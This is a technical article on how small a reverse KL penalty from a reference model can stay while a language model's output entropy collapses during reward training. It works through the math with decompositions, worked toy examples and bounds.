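# How small the reverse KL from a reference language model can be while entropy collapses

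## Reference models, the KL penalty and output diversity

The last stage of training a large language model usually uses rewards. The model writes responses, a scoring system grades them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. This tends to make the model's outputs less varied, and the model can also drift into text that scores well but reads badly. The usual safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence), which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of a frozen earlier version, the reference model. A model can lose most of its variety while this divergence stays small, so the penalty protects variety less than researchers have often suggested.

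### A language model as a distribution over responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the step until the response ends. The probability of a complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

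$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots\pi(y_n \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{n-1})$$

So the model defines a single probability distribution over all complete responses, even though it computes probabilities for only one token at a time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had a version of GPT-2 continue passages from books by 24 tokens. Its vocabulary had 50,257 tokens, so the distribution for each passage covered more than $10^{112}$ possible continuations.

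Training a language model on rewards is part of post-training, which covers everything after the initial training on large amounts of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training into three kinds of optimisation. Instruction fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate example responses. Preference fine-tuning, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards responses that people would prefer, usually as predicted by a second model trained on human comparisons. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces this second model with a checker that marks each answer right or wrong. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, written $\pi$.

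Reward alone gives a policy no reason to keep its responses varied. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best sequence, or spreads it over the best ones if several tie. This is true even with a perfect reward function, because any probability left on the second-best response lowers the average. Real training moves towards this limit without reaching it. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that many policy-gradient algorithms, the methods commonly used for this training, reduce the variety of attempts as they run, leaving the policy less able to explore.

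The penalised objective subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the expected reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. The reference is usually the model from before the reward phase. For example, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a model on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, then used it as both the policy's starting point and the fixed reference.

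The divergence is sometimes measured from a modified or updated reference rather than the original model. In their experiments on continuing text in a given style, Ziegler and colleagues sampled the pretrained model at a temperature of 0.7, which shifts probability towards the likelier tokens, and used the resulting narrower distribution as the reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a recipe that periodically replaces the reference during training with a recent snapshot of the policy. After each replacement, the measured divergence covers only the change since that snapshot.

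### Surprisal, entropy and the two directions of KL

We can define the remaining terms with a toy example. Suppose the prompt asks for a name for a ginger cat, and the reference model gives only four different answers. Training then shifts the policy towards the most common one.

| Answer | Reference probability | Policy probability | log(policy / reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmalade | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.59 |
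| Rusty | 0.25 | 0.08 | −1.14 |
| Pumpkin | 0.125 | 0.01 | −2.53 |
| Simba | 0.125 | 0.01 | −2.53 |

The surprisal of an answer is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. "Marmalade" has a surprisal of 0.69 nats under the reference model, the same as the result of a fair coin toss, and "Simba" has a surprisal of 2.08 nats.

Entropy, written $H$, is the average surprisal of a distribution's own outputs:

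$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$$

Entropy is zero when the model always gives the same answer, and with four possible answers it is at most log 4, or 1.39 nats. In the table, the reference has an entropy of 1.21 nats and the policy has 0.39. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of equally likely answers, which falls from about 3.4 for the reference to about 1.5 for the policy.

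The reverse KL divergence averages the last column of the table over the policy's own outputs:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

In the example, the reverse KL is 0.90 × 0.59 − 0.08 × 1.14 − 0.02 × 2.53, or 0.39 nats. A real model has too many possible responses to sum over, so developers estimate the KL by sampling responses from the policy and averaging their log-ratios.

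The forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, reverses the ratio and averages over the reference's outputs. Here it is 0.62 nats. If the policy never produces "Pumpkin" or "Simba" and gives "Marmalade" a probability of 0.92, the reverse KL rises only to 0.47 nats, because answers that the policy never produces do not enter its average. The forward KL becomes infinite, because a quarter of the reference's outputs are now impossible under the policy.

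Reverse KL heavily penalises the opposite kind of change. If the reference gave some fifth name a probability of one in a million and the policy raised it to one in ten, that name alone would contribute 1.15 nats. Lambert makes the general point that the reverse direction penalises a model heavily for placing probability where the reference has little. Textbooks accordingly call forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking". These labels can mislead when the divergence serves as a penalty. Both divergences are zero only when the two distributions are identical, so without a reward either penalty would hold the policy exactly at the reference. They differ in how heavily they penalise a given departure from it.

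Authors also disagree on the names. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses them as above, while *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calls $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ the forward KL. The order of $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is therefore a safer guide than the name to which divergence a paper means.

A mode is a single output, or a set of outputs of one kind, that has a large share of the reference model's probability. "Marmalade" is a mode in the first sense. The food names "Marmalade" and "Pumpkin" form a mode in the second sense, with a joint probability of 0.625. The second sense is usually more useful for long responses, because a single exact wording seldom has much probability.

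Coverage is the share of the reference's outputs that the policy still produces with non-negligible probability. If 0.05 counts as non-negligible, the policy in the table still covers "Marmalade" and "Rusty", which make up 75 per cent of the reference's outputs. Coverage can be low even when entropy is high. For example, a model that tells one joke in a thousand different wordings has high entropy over strings but covers very few of the world's jokes.

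### The coefficient and the divergence reached

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify one more nat of divergence. The final divergence also depends on how much reward is available, how long training runs, and the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the trade-off as halving $\beta$. Ziegler and colleagues standardised their reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 to keep that scale consistent, but still found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences.

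Their remedy was to choose the divergence and let $\beta$ vary. After each step $t$ a controller compared the measured divergence $D_t$ with a target $D^*$ and adjusted the price:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \left(1 + \frac{e_t}{10}\right)\beta_t, \qquad e_t = \frac{D_t}{D^*} - 1$$

Here $e_t$ is the relative error, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2. With a target of 6 nats and a measured value of 9, the error is 0.5, which is clipped to 0.2, and $\beta$ rises by 2 per cent. At 5.4 nats the error is −0.1 and $\beta$ falls by 1 per cent. Doubling $\beta$ takes about 35 capped increases in a row. Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 6 nats when they trained a model to write vivid description and 10 nats for positive text. For summarisation they went back to fixed values of $\beta$, 0.1 on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts.

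Here, a KL budget means an upper limit $K$ on the reverse KL actually reached. A target enforced by a controller approximates such a budget, and so does a rule for discarding runs. For example, *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) describes a search over starting coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4 that discarded every run whose final divergence exceeded 20, because larger divergences had tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward. A fixed $\beta$ does not set $K$ in advance, but one can measure the divergence after training and use that value as $K$.

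Developers have since moved away from controllers. According to Lambert's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, which accompanies his textbook, they now mostly use a small constant $\beta$, and many RLVR recipes for reasoning models have no KL term at all. The lecture lists GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 among the systems trained without one. It also shows the log of a run with $\beta = 0$, in which the divergence from the reference was measured but not penalized. The divergence rises during training and then fluctuates.

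### The penalty as an entropy bonus

The KL penalty predates its use on large language models. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) applied it to dialogue models and traced it to KL-control, a branch of control theory that penalises a policy for diverging from a given distribution. Ziegler and colleagues adopted it from this line of work and gave three reasons for using it. It "plays the role of an entropy bonus", and it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model's scores remain valid. In the style tasks, where people judged only the style, it was also meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

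An entropy bonus, a standard device in reinforcement learning, is an extra reward proportional to the policy's entropy. The 2019 paper does not mention modes here, but a year later Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the KL term acts as an entropy bonus, encouraging the policy to explore and "deterring it from ...". Both papers make the entropy-bonus claim when describing their method, as a reason for including the term. The main human evaluations of Stiennon and colleagues could not have tested the claim, because they sampled every model at temperature zero, which always takes the most probable next token and so removes variety from any model.

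The claim has a sound piece of algebra behind it. For a sampled response $y$, the penalty changes the reward by

$$-\beta\log\pi(y) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The average of $-\log\pi(y)$ over the policy's responses is the policy's entropy, so one of the penalty's two terms is an entropy bonus with coefficient $\beta$. The other term rewards responses that are likely under the reference. If only a few responses are very likely under the reference, this term favours concentrating on them.

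Korbak and colleagues made the strongest early case for the penalty. They argued that with it, training no longer searches for the single best response but approximates a whole distribution, the reference reweighted by reward, and that this explains how penalised training maintains the original model's fluency and diversity. Work on reasoning models has made similar claims. *Magistral* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from Mistral, reports that an explicit entropy bonus was unstable because, with the same coefficient, entropy fell on mathematics problems and exploded on a mixture of mathematics and code. It lists a KL term as another way to control entropy. *Scaling Up RL* recommends the penalty partly because it helps to maintain entropy, and *ReToolSQL* (2026) credits a small penalty early in training with preventing premature collapse. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning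 for Language Model Planning* (2025), a theoretical analysis, says that KL regularisation preserves diversity if the base model is reasonably capable. By contrast, *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) argues that the kind of divergence used in the penalty is key to preventing the loss of diversity and has been neglected.

Conjecture's widely discussed *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave stock answers to odd questions and strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random number. It originally attributed this to RLHF, but a correction at the top now states that the model was probably not trained with RLHF. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes the training as supervised fine-tuning, so the case is not evidence about the KL penalty.

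Most of these arguments concern what the penalty encourages during training. After a run, a developer instead knows the divergence that the policy reached. The targets of 6 to 10 nats in the early experiments are less strict than they sound. A policy that always returns one fixed response has a reverse KL of $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the reference gives that response, so it would meet a limit of 10 nats if $p$ were at least 1 in 22,000. What can a developer infer from a reverse KL of $K$ nats about the variety that remains?

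## Splitting reverse KL into lost entropy and a change in cross-entropy

The reverse KL is the sum of the entropy the policy has lost and a second term, which depends on how likely the policy's responses are under the reference model. The second term can be negative and cancel almost all of the lost entropy, so a developer cannot tell from a reverse KL of $K$ nats alone how much entropy the policy has lost.

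Splitting the logarithm in the definition of reverse KL separates the part that involves only the policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y) - \sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = -H(\pi) + \mathrm{CE}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the cross-entropy. To estimate it, one samples responses from the policy, looks up the surprisal of each under the reference, and takes the average. Before training, when the policy and the reference are the same, the cross-entropy equals the reference's own entropy, $H(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Adding and subtracting that starting value gives

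$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \underbrace{\left[H(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - H(\pi)\right]}_{\text{entropy lost}} + \underbrace{\left[\mathrm{CE}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - H(\pi_{\text{ref}})\right]}_{\text{change in cross-entropy}}$$

The change in cross-entropy is negative when the policy's responses have a higher average log-probability under the reference than the reference's own responses do. In the ginger cat example, the policy lost 0.824 nats of entropy. It also shifted towards "Marmalade", the reference's most likely answer, which lowered the cross-entropy by 0.437 nats. The difference is 0.387 nats, the reverse KL found earlier.

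A policy that always answers "Marmalade" and one that always answers "Simba" both have zero entropy, a loss of 1.21 nats, but the reverse KL is three times as large for "Simba". For "Marmalade", the cross-entropy falls by 0.52 nats, so the reverse KL is 0.69 nats. For "Simba", the cross-entropy rises by 0.87 nats, so the reverse KL is 2.08 nats.

KL divergence is never negative, so cross-entropy can't fall by more than the lost entropy. The reverse KL can be smaller than the lost entropy only if the policy's responses have a higher average log-probability under the reference than the reference's own responses do.

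### The cost of keeping only some responses

Under this split, a policy that always gives one response, with reference probability $p$, has a reverse KL of exactly $\log(1/p)$, because its entropy is zero and every sample has a surprisal of $\log(1/p)$ under the reference. The reverse KL doesn't depend on how the reference divides the remaining probability among other responses.

The same formula holds for a set of responses $S$ if the policy keeps their relative probabilities. To build such a policy, remove every response outside $S$ and divide the remaining probabilities by their total, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(S)$, so that they again add up to one. This operation is called conditioning on $S$. Every response that survives becomes likelier by the same factor, $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(S)$, so the log-ratio is the same for all of them and its average is

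$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \log\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(S)}$$

where $\pi_S$ is the conditioned policy. The result does not depend on anything specific to language models: *LITE* (2025), a paper on estimating which of several uncertain quantities is the largest, proves it for any probability distribution and any event of non-zero probability.

Suppose 5 per cent of a reference model's jokes are puns about cheese. A policy that tells only those jokes, in their original proportions, has a reverse KL of log 20, or 3.0 nats. This is half the 6-nat target that Ziegler and colleagues set for vivid description.

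When a checker marks answers right or wrong, it is natural to condition the reference model on the correct answers. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, show that the reverse KL is then the logarithm of one over the reference model's accuracy. A model that answers a question correctly a quarter of the time could become perfect on it with a reverse KL of log 4, or 1.39 nats.

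The same paper splits a model's entropy by correctness. If $\rho$ is the accuracy, and $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the entropies of the correct and incorrect responses taken separately, then

$$H(\pi) = h(\rho) + \rho H^+ + (1-\rho)H^-$$

where $h(\rho) = -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$ is the entropy of the right-or-wrong outcome alone, at most 0.69 nats. When Huang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on a set of competition mathematics problems, the incorrect responses usually had several times the entropy of the correct ones. To see what this implies, take made-up values of 20 nats for the correct responses, 80 for the incorrect ones and an accuracy of a quarter. The model's entropy is then 65.6 nats, and conditioning on correctness removes 45.6 of them at a cost of 1.39. This policy has lost no variety among correct answers, since their relative probabilities are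 unchanged. A large fall in entropy at a small KL is therefore not always harmful.

Conditioning is also the cheapest way to stay inside a set. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a proof that takes only a few lines. Let $q$ be any policy that produces only responses in $S$. For those responses, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}(S)\,\pi_S(y)$. Substituting this into the definition of reverse KL gives

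$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y\in S} q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(S)\,\pi_S(y)} = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_S) + \log\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(S)}$$

The last term is the same for every such policy, and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_S)$ is zero only when $q$ is the conditioned policy, so the conditioned policy has the smallest reverse KL. This result is much older than RLVR. *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011) uses it to justify keeping the original relative probabilities of strings selected from scanned text. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) derives conditional probability as the distribution closest to the original among those that give the event a probability of one.

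The extra term, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_S)$, measures how much the policy changes relative probabilities within $S$. If the cheese-pun policy always produced one pun that makes up a tenth of the reference's cheese puns, this term would add $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats. The total would be 5.3 nats, which equals $\log(1/0.005)$, where 0.005 is that pun's probability under the reference. Among policies confined to $S$, only the one that keeps the reference's proportions has a reverse KL as low as $\log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(S))$.

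*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) similarly states that a policy can meet the usual training objective by concentrating on a narrow subset of high-reward responses while remaining close to the reference in KL. By the formula, this subset can contain few responses or have little entropy, but it can't have too little probability under the reference. If a policy puts all its probability on a set with a reference probability of one in a million, its KL is at least 13.8 nats, however high the set's reward.

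### One common answer and a trillion rare ones

The gap between lost entropy and KL can be very large. Consider a reference that gives one answer half the time and otherwise picks evenly from $10^{12}$ different answers. Each of these rare answers has a probability of $5\times10^{-13}$ and a surprisal of 28.3 nats, while the common answer has a surprisal of 0.69. The entropy of the reference is the average of the two:

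$$H(\pi_{\text{ref}}) = 0.5\times 0.69 + 0.5\times 28.32 = 14.5 \text{ nats}$$

This corresponds to two million equally likely answers. Now suppose that training produces a policy that always gives the common answer. Its entropy is zero, so it has lost all 14.5 nats. The cross-entropy falls from 14.5 nats to 0.69, a change of −13.8. The reverse KL is therefore

$$14.5 - 13.8 = 0.69 \text{ nats}$$

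which is log 2, as the formula for a single response requires. An effective two million answers have become one, and the divergence is the same as for the "Marmalade" policy, whose reference had only four answers to begin with.

The lost entropy can be arbitrarily large while the reverse KL stays the same. With $10^{24}$ rare answers instead of $10^{12}$, the reference has an entropy of 28.3 nats, and collapse onto the common answer still gives a reverse KL of only 0.69 nats. So no fixed multiple of the reverse KL bounds the lost entropy for every reference. The common answer does not need a probability as high as one half. If its probability were 1 per cent, with the remainder spread evenly over the $10^{12}$ rare answers, collapse would remove 27.4 nats of entropy and give a reverse KL of 4.6 nats.

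If the reference is instead uniform over $10^{12}$ answers, every answer has a surprisal of 27.6 nats. The cross-entropy is then 27.6 nats for every policy, so its change is always zero and the reverse KL equals the lost entropy. Collapse onto one answer loses 27.6 nats of entropy, so the reverse KL is also 27.6 nats. *LASER* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning from recorded data, proves the corresponding identity for continuous distributions, that entropy is a constant minus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution.

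The two references differ in how far the surprisal of their most likely answer is below the average. Under a uniform reference, all answers are equally likely, so changing the policy cannot lower its cross-entropy. In the uneven example, the average surprisal is 14.5 nats but one answer has a surprisal of only 0.69, so collapsing onto that answer lowers the cross-entropy by 13.8 nats.

### Policies that keep a little probability elsewhere

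Language models rarely give any response a probability of exactly one, so in practice the cost of collapse is about $\log(1/p)$ rather than exactly that. Suppose the policy gives the common answer a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ and shares the remaining $\varepsilon$ among the other answers in the reference's proportions. Its reverse KL is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{p} + \varepsilon\log\frac{\varepsilon}{1-p}$$

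Dymetman derives the same expression as the smallest reverse KL needed to raise the share of correct answers from $p$ to $1-\varepsilon$. This minimum increases with that share and reaches $\log(1/p)$ when $\varepsilon$ is zero. A policy that has almost collapsed therefore has a slightly smaller reverse KL than one that has collapsed completely, provided that it distributes its remaining probability in proportion to the reference.

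The table compares several policies under the uneven reference with $10^{12}$ rare answers. Figures are in nats, and small differences in the sums are due to rounding.

| Policy | Entropy | Entropy lost | Change in cross-entropy | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 14.51 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% common answer, 10% spread over the rare ones | 3.09 | 11.42 | −11.05 | 0.37 |
| 99% common answer, 1% spread over the rare ones | 0.33 | 14.18 | −13.54 | 0.64 |
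| Common answer only | 0 | 14.51 | −13.82 | 0.69 |
| Rare answers only, evenly spread | 27.63 | −13.12 | +13.82 | 0.69 |
| A single rare answer | 0 | 14.51 | +13.82 | 28.32 |

A policy that always gives the common answer and one that never gives it both have a reverse KL of 0.69 nats, because each is the reference conditioned on a set of answers with probability one half. The first has zero entropy and the second has nearly twice the reference's entropy, so a developer cannot tell from the reverse KL alone which policy training produced.

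The reverse KL also depends on where the policy puts its leftover probability. If the policy in the third row put its spare 1 per cent on a single rare answer instead of spreading it, the reverse KL would rise from 0.64 to 0.91 nats. If that 1 per cent went to a string of gibberish with a reference probability of $10^{-100}$, the total would be about 2.9 nats, most of it due to text that appears once in a hundred samples. So a near-collapsed policy can also have a reverse KL above $\log(1/p)$, and a higher divergence does not necessarily mean that the policy has lost more variety.

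### The entropy bonus inside the penalty

The obvious objection is that a KL penalty contains an entropy bonus and should therefore resist collapse. It does contain one, but the cross-entropy term enters the penalised objective with the same coefficient:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] + \beta H(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{CE}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In effect, the developer trains with an entropy bonus on a modified reward, $r(x,y) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, whose second term favors responses that are likely under the reference model. In the example with $10^{12}$ rare answers, this term is 27.6$\beta$ higher for the common answer than for each rare one.

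Without a reward, the entropy bonus alone would spread the policy evenly over all the answers, lowering the common answer's probability from one half to about one in a trillion. The cross-entropy term alone would put all the probability on the common answer. Together, the two terms balance exactly at the reference. When training moves the policy from the reference to the common answer, the change in the entropy bonus lowers the objective by 14.5$\beta$, and the change in the cross-entropy term raises it by 13.8$\beta$.

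A reward can easily outweigh the net penalty of 0.69$\beta$. For news summaries, Ziegler and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward with a standard deviation of 1 on the reference's outputs. With those values, the policy that gives only the common answer beats the reference once its average reward is 0.07 higher. If the objective instead had an entropy bonus with the same coefficient and no cross-entropy term, the policy's average reward would have to be 1.45 higher.

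The penalty prevents complete collapse at the optimum. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the penalty's slope becomes infinitely steep, so moving a sufficiently small amount of probability off the common answer always reduces the penalty by more than it reduces the reward. But going from 100 to 99 per cent on the common answer reduces the reverse KL by only 0.06 nats. A policy at 99 per cent has an effective 1.4 answers, so preventing complete collapse does little for variety.

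*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, which first applied the penalty to dialogue, writes out the two terms separately. It describes one as a reward for realistic actions and the other as analogous to entropy regularisation, and motivates the latter by noting that dialogue models tend to collapse onto a few repeated replies. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) use the same split, point out that standard RLHF gives both terms the same weight, and propose choosing the weights separately.

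Slocum and colleagues also name the KL penalty as a cause of lost diversity in trained models. The decomposition supports a weaker claim, that something other than the penalty has to move the policy away from the reference, and that the cross-entropy term then keeps the penalty small for some of the possible moves.

The objection holds for a uniform reference, where the cross-entropy term is constant and only the entropy bonus remains. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) notes that the penalised objective then matches, up to a constant, that of Soft Actor–Critic, a standard algorithm with an explicit entropy bonus. The paper also explains that with a non-uniform reference, the penalty discourages exploration where the reference is confident and encourages it where the reference is uncertain. Both effects appear in the example of $10^{12}$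 rare answers. The reference is uniform among the rare answers, so the penalty strongly discourages settling on any one of them, which would give a reverse KL of 28.3 nats. The penalty does very little to discourage settling on the common answer.

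## The least KL that a given loss of entropy can cost

A policy that always gives the reference's most common answer can lose any amount of entropy with a reverse KL of 0.69 nats, as the example with $10^{12}$ rare answers showed. Most training stops short of total collapse. For a smaller loss of entropy, the minimum reverse KL depends on the reference, but the policy that achieves it is always obtained by raising every response's reference probability to a common power and renormalising.

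### The cheapest policy for a given entropy

Reverse KL is cross-entropy minus entropy. With the policy's entropy fixed, the cheapest policy is therefore the one with the lowest cross-entropy, whose responses are on average the likeliest under the reference. To find it, attach a Lagrange multiplier $1/\gamma$ to the entropy constraint and a multiplier $\nu$ to the requirement that the probabilities add up to one. Then set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

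$$-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{1}{\gamma}\left(\log\pi(y) + 1\right) + \nu = 0$$

The solution is the power distribution:

$$\pi_\gamma(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^\gamma}{Z_\gamma}, \qquad Z_\gamma = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^\gamma$$

At $\gamma = 1$ this distribution is the reference. A response twice as likely as another under the reference becomes $2^\gamma$ times as likely, so raising $\gamma$ shifts probability toward responses that are more likely under the reference. As $\gamma \to \infty$, all the probability goes to the most likely response.

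A zero derivative does not prove that this is a minimum, but one more line does. KL divergence is never negative, so for any policy $\pi$

$$0 \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\gamma) = -H(\pi) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CE}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log Z_\gamma$$

The right-hand side is zero only when $\pi = \pi_\gamma$, so any other policy with the same entropy has a higher cross-entropy and therefore a higher reverse KL.

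Starting from $\pi_\gamma$, removing a little more entropy raises the KL by at least $1 - 1/\gamma$ nats per nat of entropy removed. This minimum rate starts at zero and approaches one only as $\gamma$ becomes very large. If several responses tie for the most likely, the power distributions approach a uniform distribution over them, and removing each further nat of entropy from there adds a full nat of KL. Under a uniform reference, every response ties, so the rate is one from the start.

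In the example, the $10^{12}$ rare answers stay equally likely at every power, and only the common answer's share changes. The table gives the least reverse KL for several losses of entropy. Its last column is an approximation explained below.

| Entropy lost (nats) | Exponent $\gamma$ | Share of the common answer | Least reverse KL (nats) | Small-loss approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.005 | 53.6% | 0.0026 | 0.0026 |
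| 7.25 (half) | 1.041 | 75.8% | 0.139 | 0.138 |
| 10 | 1.063 | 85.2% | 0.274 | 0.262 |
| 14.51 (all) | infinite | 100% | 0.693 | 0.551 |

Raising the common answer from 50 to 53.6 per cent removes a nat of entropy and adds about 0.003 nats of KL. When half the entropy is gone, removing another nat adds only about 0.04. The policies that gave the common answer 90 and 99 per cent of the time, with the rest spread over the rare ones, were power distributions with exponents of 1.08 and 1.17, so no policy with the same entropy as either has a smaller reverse KL.

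The ginger cat policy's reverse KL was also close to the minimum for its entropy of 0.39 nats. A power distribution with an exponent of about 3.4 has the same entropy, and its reverse KL is less than 0.001 lower.

### The floor that a KL budget puts under entropy

The inequality above also gives a lower bound on reverse KL, stated in terms of Rényi entropy. The Rényi entropy of order $\gamma$ is

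$$H_\gamma(\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^\gamma$$

It generalises ordinary entropy, which is the limit at order 1, and gives more weight to likely responses as the order rises. The uneven reference has an entropy of 14.5 nats at order 1, 10.9 at order 1.04, 1.39 at order 2 and 0.69 at infinite order. Since $\log Z_\gamma$ equals $(1-\gamma)H_\gamma(\pi_{\text{ref}})$, rearranging the inequality gives, for every policy and every $\gamma$ above 1,

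$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \ge \frac{\gamma-1}{\gamma}\left(H_\gamma(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - H(\pi)\right)$$

with equality when $\pi$ is $\pi_\gamma$.

The bound above is a special case of a known formula. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) expresses the Rényi divergence between two distributions by minimising, over a third distribution, a combination of its KL divergences from the two. The bound is the case where the two are the reference and the uniform distribution. *A Variational Characterization of Rényi Divergences* (Anantharam, 2017) gives a similar characterisation.

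If training keeps the reverse KL within a budget $K$, the bound becomes a floor under the policy's entropy:

$$H(\pi) \ge H_\gamma(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \frac{\gamma}{\gamma-1}K$$

A developer may use whichever order gives the highest floor. The simplest version comes from letting $\gamma$ grow without limit. The Rényi entropy then becomes the min-entropy, $\log(1/p_{\max})$, where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the reference's most likely response:

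$$H(\pi) \ge \log\frac{1}{p_{\max}} - K$$

Suppose the reference model's most likely response has a probability of 1 in 22,000, which gives a min-entropy of 10 nats. If the policy's KL from the reference is at most 6 nats, its entropy is at least 4 nats, equivalent to 55 equally likely responses. When the KL limit $K$ is at least $\log(1/p_{\max})$, here 10 nats, no positive lower bound on entropy is possible, because the limit allows a policy that always returns the most likely response and so has zero entropy.

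With smaller budgets, the min-entropy floor can be far too low. Under the uneven reference, a budget of 0.1 nats gives a floor of 0.59 nats, but the lowest entropy a policy can reach is 8.3 nats. An order of about 1.03 gives the correct value. For a uniform reference, the min-entropy floor is exact.

Finding a language model's most likely complete response is also hard in practice. Sampling at temperature zero produces a response whose probability is at most $p_{\max}$, so its surprisal is at least the min-entropy. A developer can therefore use this surprisal to show that a KL floor is too low to be useful, but not to establish a floor.

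### Small losses and the variance of surprisal

For small losses, a single property of the reference sets the cost: the variance of its surprisal, written $V$, which measures how unevenly likely its responses are. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, show that when $\gamma$ is close to 1,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\gamma\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \approx \frac{(\gamma-1)^2}{2}V$$

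Over the same small step, the cross-entropy falls by about $(\gamma-1)V$. Entropy lost is the reverse KL plus the fall in cross-entropy, and the KL is negligible beside the fall when $\gamma - 1$ is small. The loss $L$ is therefore about $(\gamma-1)V$, and substituting for $\gamma - 1$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{L^2}{2V}$$

Halving a small loss of entropy thus quarters the least KL it requires. In the uneven example, the common and rare answers differ in surprisal by 27.6 nats and each kind appears half the time, so $V$ is 191. In the table, the approximation holds well until more than half the entropy is lost.

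Surprisal under the ginger cat reference has a variance of 0.33, so losing 0.1 nats of entropy requires a KL of at least 0.015 nats, compared with 0.00003 in the uneven example. If the surprisal of a longer response had a standard deviation of 20 nats, its variance would be 400, and a policy could lose 10 nats of entropy with a KL of about 0.125 nats. That loss would divide the effective number of responses by 22,000.

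Yang and colleagues use the expansion to explain why the same exponent $\gamma$ barely changes the policy on a prompt where all responses are about equally likely, but nearly collapses it on one where they are not.

### A bound over all references with the same number of responses

A developer who doesn't know the reference's surprisal can still bound the KL divergence from below using the loss of entropy. *Tight bound on relative entropy by entropy difference* (Reeb and Wolf, 2013) derives the smallest possible KL divergence between two distributions over $d$ outcomes whose entropies differ by a given amount. The work was motivated by thermodynamics, and the proof covers quantum states as well as ordinary probabilities.
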